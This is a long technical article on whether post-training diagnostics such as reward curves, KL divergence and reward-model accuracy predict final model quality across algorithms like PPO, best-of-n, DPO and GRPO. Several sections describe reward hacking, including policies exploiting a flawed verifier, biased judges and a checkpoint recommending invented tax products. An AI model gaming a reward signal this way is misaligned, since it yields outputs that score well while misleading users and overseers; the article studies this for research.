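The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which accuracy follows a smooth curve. It is not how often small runs pick the better method, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Small runs can pick the better method even when the curve isn't smooth, and can pick the worse one when it is. In this invented example, methods A and B each have three small runs and one large run.

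| Task | Method | Small | Medium | Larger | Target size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | A | 40% | 44% | 48% | 52% |
| Smooth | B | 32% | 39% | 46% | 53% |
| Irregular | A | 30% | 26% | 33% | 51% |
| Irregular | B | 27% | 24% | 29% | 46% |

On the smooth task, A leads in every small run but loses at the target size. Extending both lines would predict this reversal only if the forecasts were accurate to within a point. On the irregular task, no formula fitted to the small runs would predict 51%, but A leads at every size, so the choice is easy.

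Forecasts are more likely to pick the better of two methods when their errors for the two methods are correlated. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of 3 points, the true difference is 2 points, and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is $3\sqrt2 \approx 4.2$ points, and the forecasts pick the better method 68% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in the difference is 1.3 points, and the forecasts pick the better method 93% of the time. A task on which scores are hard to forecast can therefore still be useful for comparing methods, if the forecasting errors are similar for each method.

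Two methods that share their data, tokeniser and test format are more likely to share their errors, because the same quirks of the task affect both. A change of corpus can shift the whole relation between loss and accuracy for one method but not the other. When the corpus changes, the irregular patterns are a reason to compare small models by their average performance on as many tasks as possible, and to give less weight to loss.

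The 39% figure applies more directly to forecasts of a particular ability. A team that wants to know whether its next model will have a specific ability, useful or dangerous, has no second method whose errors could offset those in its forecast. If the task is one of the irregular ones, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting when performance will rise.

DataDecide's 80% success rate also applies only to choices between corpora, over a roughly eightfold increase in parameters, in models that had only been pretrained. The normalisation study made only one comparison between architectures, and one success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

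## Does rising reward mean the same under another training algorithm?

Post-training adds the reward, a diagnostic that pretraining lacks. The training algorithm directly optimises the reward, so a rising reward curve mostly shows that the optimisation is working. The responses may have stopped improving long before, or may be getting worse. In overoptimisation, the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Verma's run, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, fits this pattern. Every algorithm that researchers have examined closely can overoptimise, but the point at which it happens and the diagnostic readings at that point differ between algorithms.

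### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To see overoptimisation, researchers have to measure true quality many times during a run, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the responses with both that model and the gold one. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

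One prompt in their best-of-n runs was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of -0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward is this erratic on single questions, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

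Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. A response whose reward is $x$ above average then has an expected gold reward of

$$x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

above average. If the variances are equal, each extra point of reward is worth half a point of gold. Progress is slower than the reward suggests, but it never reverses. A constant error does no harm either. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a reward equal to true quality plus a constant ranks every response correctly.

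Quality can fall only if the reward model is wrong about the kind of response that optimisation leads to. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any in those data.

### Two curves with different peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under PPO they had to estimate the divergence from samples, but for best-of-n there is a formula. Describe each response by $u$, the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats. Under the starting policy, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the log-ratio of the two is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ over the winners is $-1/n$, which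 gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 therefore has a divergence of 5.9. The formula is in general an upper bound, and it is exact only when ties are negligible and no single response is likely. If a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever $n$ is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate.

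With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The fitted numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For both methods, $b$, which controls the decline, shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is about 10. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start of a run.

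Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = e^{2(a/b-1)}$$

Suppose $a = 1$ for both methods, and $b$ is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. With these invented values, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 6.25 and reinforcement learning at $e^3$, or about 20.

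| KL divergence | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.58 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.79 (peak) |

A team that tuned its KL limit on best-of-n and then moved to PPO would stop at 6.25 and miss about an eighth of the available gain. A team that moved from PPO to best-of-n with a limit of 20 would never reach the limit, because that takes more than a billion draws per prompt, and best-of-n would overoptimise long before then. At a divergence of 9, which takes about 22,000 draws, best-of-n is already past its peak while reinforcement learning is still improving. The invented constants unrealistically put reinforcement learning ahead from the start, whereas in the experiments it improved and overoptimised more slowly than best-of-n per unit of KL divergence.

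Reinforcement learning produces more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling because the measure counts every change in the policy, useful or not. Suppose the starting policy opens one reply in a thousand with the word "Certainly", and training makes it open every reply that way. That habit alone adds $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9, to the divergence, more than choosing the best of 1,000 responses adds. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy wrote, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimised.

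PPO and best-of-n differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source of the training responses. Both of their algorithms used the IPO loss, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. The offline version learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, while the online version learned from new pairs generated by the current policy and labeled by a preference model. They measured performance as win rate against a fixed strong policy, with an 11-billion-parameter gold model as judge.

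On all four datasets, the win rates of both the online and offline versions rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their peak win rates were higher, even though the offline results pooled runs with many hyperparameter settings and the online results came from one barely tuned setting. Tang and colleagues then saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them. Most of the gap remained on three of the datasets, so seeing a wider range of responses does not fully explain the online version's advantage. A KL reading from a DPO-type run therefore can't be interpreted the same way in an online run, even when the loss is identical.

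KL readings have carried over better between offline algorithms. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several loss functions for offline training and found that performance peaked at a similar level and a similar KL divergence with each. Policy size also made little difference in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

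### What the reward itself still tells

PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against reward-model score, leaving out KL divergence. This is the best evidence that a reward-model score keeps some of its meaning when the algorithm changes, though the match is only approximate. Early on, PPO needed a larger rise in reward-model score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and later it peaked at a higher gold reward. Comparing the two at equal reward-model scores would therefore slightly overrate PPO at first and underrate it near the peak.

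Even a change within PPO can shift the relation between reward and quality. With a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher reward-model score at a given divergence but no higher gold reward, so the same score meant lower quality than in runs without the penalty. In these experiments the penalty affected the gold reward only as early stopping would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also found no satisfactory formula for the reward-model score and could predict the gold reward more easily, but an ordinary training run records only the reward-model score.

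The experiment used one family of models and one collection of prompts, and it treated a large "gold" reward model as the truth. Small reward models that learned from the gold model may share its blind spots, and the experiment could not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. The policies were also too weak to exploit a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues say their curves may not hold for policies that can.

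Later work extends the pattern to GRPO and to other sources of reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used a flawed checking program to supply the reward. Before GRPO training, the program accepted 69.5% of test responses, more than half of them wrong. After training, it accepted 99.4%, but the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The result was the same for all five random seeds. The exploit was already common in the starting model, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast GRPO amplifies a known flaw than of how often GRPO finds one.

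A flaw in the reward may do no damage during a run if the policy rarely triggers it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on scores from biased judges. When the judge favoured certain words or responses that praised themselves, the reward climbed while an unbiased score fell or levelled off. This did not happen with a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset or a certain format on another, probably because the starting model seldom produced either. When the two scores did diverge, they began to do so at widely varying points in training.

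Reward can also rise without any change in quality. Wahi describes a system that its developers improved by rewriting its prompt, without training. One rewrite used vocabulary the judge favoured and raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

None of these reward curves shows where true quality starts to fall, because the measured reward rises both before and after that point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and two similar selection methods, expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Its procedure for finding that peak requires collecting true quality scores only once. PPO and DPO have no comparable guarantee, so a team that switches to them has to measure quality at several points during training.

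### Methods without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which each use a different loss function. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL constraint. They measured win rate against the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, instead of the gold reward.

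For all three algorithms, win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so overoptimisation began well before they had seen any pair twice. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning curve, $d(a - b\log d)$, to these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n curve, did about as well. The fits therefore don't show which of the two curves DPO-type methods follow, even though the curves have different peaks and very different declines. With 256 test prompts, each win rate also has a sampling error of about three percentage points. The results are good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but a poor basis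 for forecasting where a new DPO run will peak.

Model size mattered here, unlike in the PPO experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached high KL divergences and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less and, with IPO, hardly at all. A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy but kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

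Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two raters disagree about which of the first two is better. If the reference model gives those two equal probabilities, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probabilities. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% minimise the loss, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody has rated the third response. In a small artificial problem with a single preference pair, all three algorithms moved much of the probability to sequences that were not in the data. DPO can therefore drift towards responses that the preference data doesn't cover, whereas PPO overoptimises by finding responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

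### A limit that depends on the data

The amount of preference data may set the safe KL divergence as much as the algorithm does. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat post-training as picking one response from many whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution. They prove that the expected gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

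where $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold rewards, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of preference comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.001$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 6.4, and the largest possible gain is 3.6. A KL budget above 6.4 can't raise that ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 5%.

While $K$ is the smaller term, the bound grows with $\sqrt K$, the $d$ of the earlier curves. It levels off once the amount of data becomes the limit. The bound does not describe the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but it implies that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

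Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of data by training reward models on $M$ comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains open, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse.

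The law held both for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which gives each response a weight that rises exponentially with its reward and is the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This only partly tests a change of algorithm, because both methods reweighted the same 8,192 responses per prompt from the starting policy, and Aouad and colleagues trained no policy. A policy trained with PPO can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never produce, and a reward model is most likely to be wrong about those. Still, the result is a good reason not to copy a KL limit from a paper that used much more preference data, even if the algorithm is the same.

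### Prompt by prompt

The studies so far averaged over prompts, but *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) followed 64 individual prompts from one checkpoint to the next in small policies, about the size of GPT-2. The paper counts a transition as reward hacking if the reward for the response to a prompt rises while the score from the main judge, a Claude model, falls. Under aggressive PPO, which had no KL penalty, this happened in 37 of 256 transitions, or 14%.

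In one case from a PPO variant, the prompt asked for advice on tax software. The earlier checkpoint recommended real products, while the later one recommended invented ones, "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from -0.38 to -0.20, but the judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10.

In the aggressive runs, the reward was an even weaker indicator of quality than the 14% figure suggests. In 136 of the 256 transitions, the reward or the judge's score did not change. The other 120 divide as follows.

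| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

The reward and the judge's score moved in the same direction in 53 of the 120 cases (44%), no better than chance. When the reward rose, the judge's score was more likely to fall than to rise. Some of this is probably noise. A high previous score from the judge was the strongest predictor of reward hacking in Abahana's main statistical model, as one would expect if responses that scored high by luck tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study also has only one judge score per response and no repeated training runs.

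Checkpoint averages hid reward hacking on individual prompts in 3 of 12 settings. Under PPO with a weak KL penalty, for example, the average reward and the average judge score rose together in three of four transitions between checkpoints, and none of the four counted as reward hacking. For individual prompts, 19 of the 256 transitions counted as reward hacking. Averages are meant to absorb a few losses, so this doesn't prove that the run went wrong, but a team that cares about particular kinds of prompt can't rely on the average.

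Abahana found no reward hacking in 512 transitions under the DPO and SFT reference settings. Reward hacking requires both the reward and the judge's score to change, and they never changed together in these transitions. In 418 of them, neither changed, almost certainly because the model gave the same response word for word. In the other 94, only one changed. These transitions therefore can't show whether reward and quality move together under DPO, or whether DPO is safer than PPO. A fair comparison would need DPO runs that change the responses as much as the PPO runs did.

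## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict the model it trains?

A team that plans to train a policy on a reward model first has to pick one, and it usually picks by test accuracy. This is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

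where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A reward model that orders 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 72%, and guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy became the standard measure partly because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare reward models with different scales. It also takes much less compute than the direct test, which is to train a policy with every candidate reward model and compare the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call that test prohibitively expensive. The goal is still a good policy, however, and there were early doubts about whether accuracy predicts one. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did.

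### One benchmark, two methods

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test because it compares one benchmark with the results of two methods. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark takes about eight minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model.

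For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues used a fine-tuned model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each question in seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of its selected responses was 0.87. Stronger language models were unsuitable because too many of their 16 responses were correct for the choice to matter.

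They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows the range of results for each group of reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
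| Tülu lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tülu lineage, other training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark can distinguish working reward models from broken ones. But among the nine working models that match the policy, benchmark scores differ by up to 19 points. The policies trained against them with PPO differ by at most 1.2 points, with no sign that higher-scoring reward models produce better policies.

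The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, but they hardly helped in PPO. The top scorer raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 54.5, and changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Tülu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so their lineages separated only in post-training. The two reward models whose training prompts did not match the PPO prompts did better than the three Llama Instruct models, but still worse than the nine.

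Over all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, it is -0.72. For the same 14 reward models and the same starting policy, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.65, so its sign depends on the algorithm.

Other benchmarks showed the same split. On the original RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models scored higher than all nine matched ones but trained worse policies. A team using it to choose between a matched and a mismatched reward model would have chosen wrong in all 45 pairs, as in the invented example of methods A and B.

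Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished one. That is sensible, but the evidence on lineage covers only one policy and one reward model lineage different from the policy's own. They also found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, which may or may not explain the lineage effect.

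### Order and spread

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why accuracy matters more for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them.

In the simplest case, the policy keeps one adjustable number (a logit) for each response $y$, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A training step changes the logit in proportion to

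$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's probability and $\bar r$ the average reward over the policy's own responses. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every change is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average of $(r(y)-\bar r)^2$ over the policy's responses. Accuracy ignores the size of the differences, so a reward model can have any accuracy and almost any variance.

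They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result also holds for the gold reward. The proof has to show both that the first step is small and that later steps can't grow quickly.

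In an invented example, a policy gives a poor, fair or good response, each with probability 1/3. The responses have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the policy's average quality starts at 0.5. One reward model ranks the three responses correctly but gives them similar scores. Another gives them widely spaced scores but ranks the poor response above the fair one.

| | Flat | Steep |
|---|---|---|
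| Rewards for poor, fair, good | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.20, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.19 |
| Average quality after one training step | 0.501 | 0.547 |
| Average quality with best-of-2 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

With a learning rate of 1, the steep model improves the policy more than 40 times as much in one step as the flat model does. With best-of-2, the flat model does better because it ranks the responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

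The steep model's mistake does little harm here because the model still ranks the good response first. If it had ranked the poor response first, it would have trained the policy toward that response just as quickly. The algorithm also matters, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which would remove the flat model's disadvantage in this example.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model as the gold reward. They optimized the policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others but does not divide by their spread. They trained five reward models on preference pairs, some generated by the policy and some taken from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between gold rewards while keeping their order. After all the reward models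 were put on one scale, the sixth had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.11, while the other five had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses and variances of 0.31 to 0.63.

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. The correlations rest on only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy can't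 be generalized to ordinary reward models.

The accuracy ranking also depended on the test pairs. The reward model trained only on the existing dataset was the most accurate of the five on that dataset's responses, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59%. A benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore have ranked it first.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, to train several policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned also rose the most during training, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with it.

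Reward variance could explain the PPO results of the Llama-based reward models. They did very well at choosing among the Tülu model's responses in best-of-16, so they can't have been bad at ranking the policy's responses before PPO training, at least on those test questions. They may have given those responses scores that were too close together, or they may have misjudged the kinds of response that PPO reached later. Misjudging later responses matters less for best-of-n, and *GRAM* (2025) also found that PPO exploits reward models more than best-of-n does.

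### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they are language models that read two responses, write an explanation and then name the better one. Their accuracy depends only on which response they name. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on pairs of responses from three benchmarks.

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
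|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Unsound explanations, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Unsound explanations, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have almost identical accuracy as reward models. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same set-up, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general conversation, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

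They explain this with the lower half of the table, which shows how often a correct verdict came with a rationale that missed the real reason. They call this spurious correctness. In their example, someone says a presentation went terribly, and one reply is kind while the other is clinical. The judge rightly prefers the kind reply, but its reason is that the reply has a bulleted list, so a policy trained by this judge may learn to write lists.

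Lai and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the fidelity score, which counts a pair only if both the verdict and the explanation are right. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gets 74.1% of verdicts right and RRM-32B gets 74.7%, but only 60% and 41% of those correct verdicts have correct explanations, so their fidelity scores are 44.5% and 30.6%. Their remedy, R-Align, applies the same standard in training. A judge ordinarily gets a reward of 1 for every correct verdict, but R-Align gives the reward only if a second language model also finds that the judge's explanation matches a reference explanation.

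Ordinary training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but unsound explanations also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy reached 76.3% and unsound explanations fell to 29.2%. The starting policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests. Training with the ordinary judge raised that average to 59.4, and training with the R-Align judge raised it to 61.7. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the average was 57.6 for the ordinary judge and 59.7 for the R-Align judge.

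Lai and colleagues report correlations with policy performance, across all their judges, of 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score. Much of this gap comes from the one collapse. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy therefore predicted ordinary differences between judges fairly well but did not predict the collapse.

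The fidelity score also depends on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether other explanations matched them. This gives an advantage to judges that reason like Gemini, although Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's decisions against human annotators.

### Where accuracy does predict the result

Frick and colleagues provide the best evidence that test accuracy is predictive, and theirs is the only study here in which people judged the trained policies. They used nine popular reward models to label nine datasets of 8,000 prompts each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each dataset with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two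 anonymous models. The copies received 12,190 votes in six days.

Accuracy on PPE, the researchers' own collection of human preferences from the same website, predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. It predicted them better than several more elaborate statistics, such as how well a reward model reproduces the ranking of 20 known language models. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the prompt categories on which a reward model was weakest, which is consistent with the idea that policies exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so that benchmark could do little to distinguish them.

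Frick and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 comes from nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They compared many statistics before naming the best, and they caution that they tested only one base model and offline DPO. In their procedure, the reward model chooses among 16 responses from the starting policy, which resembles best-of-16 more than PPO. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the correlation between PPE's human-preference accuracy and the results is about -0.3 when the three deliberately poor reward models are excluded.

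Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that accuracy predicts PPO results, though less well than best-of-n results. They made ten reward models of varying quality by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each in turn served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they trained a policy on the non-gold model and measured its gain as a share of the gain from training on the gold reward. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Judging by Kendall's tau, accuracy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly for best-of-n and 73% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

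All ten reward models started from the same model as the policy, so this experiment tests changes of prompts but not of lineage. As Wen and colleagues reworded more of the test prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy predicted best-of-n results about as well as before but predicted PPO results steadily less well. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics and 0.15 with PPO results. The most informative test pairs for PPO were those whose chosen response ranked near the top, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards such responses. For best-of-n, pairs with a middling chosen response were more informative. A team can therefore improve the diagnostic by building its test set for the algorithm it plans to use. Wen and colleagues also got higher correlations by including more responses per prompt.

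Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers, of two generally good responses, the one that suits a particular user. They call accuracy on it a faithful predictor of policy quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, against at most 0.14 for two older benchmarks of personal preference. But the comparison covers only six reward models and one policy with half a billion parameters. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about one time in four. Ma and colleagues point out that each reward model's accuracy comes from hundreds of pairs. This makes the individual scores precise, but the correlation is still computed from six reward models.

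The most recent study found both outcomes in one set of experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to judge short stories. They then used these judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to compare. As a proxy for true quality, they used a fixed 32-billion-parameter judge and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarise many pairwise comparisons in one number per model.

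When judges differed greatly in accuracy, the more accurate ones trained better policies. One 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before giving its verdict, improved from 60% to 83% accuracy with training, and policies trained with it reached a higher peak than those trained with the untrained version. With judges that give only a verdict, policies peaked at 961 when the judge was trained and 476 when it was not. Larger verdict-only judges also trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

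Trained judges that reason first were more accurate at every size than those that give only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. The 32-billion-parameter judge also gives only verdicts, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

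The result also depended on the length of training. With the trained reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained judge, the policy's rating was 542 at that step, so a team that compared only the final policies would have concluded that the untrained judge, with 60% accuracy, was better for training.

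## Do scores from fine-tuning and preference training predict the final model?

Teams that post-train a model in stages usually choose which version to carry forward by its score at the end of each stage. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that score is accuracy on test problems, but if reinforcement learning comes next, the target is the model's accuracy after that stage. A DPO run logs a loss, a margin and an accuracy, all calculated on a fixed set of responses, while the target is the quality of the responses the model writes itself.

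### A better start and a worse finish

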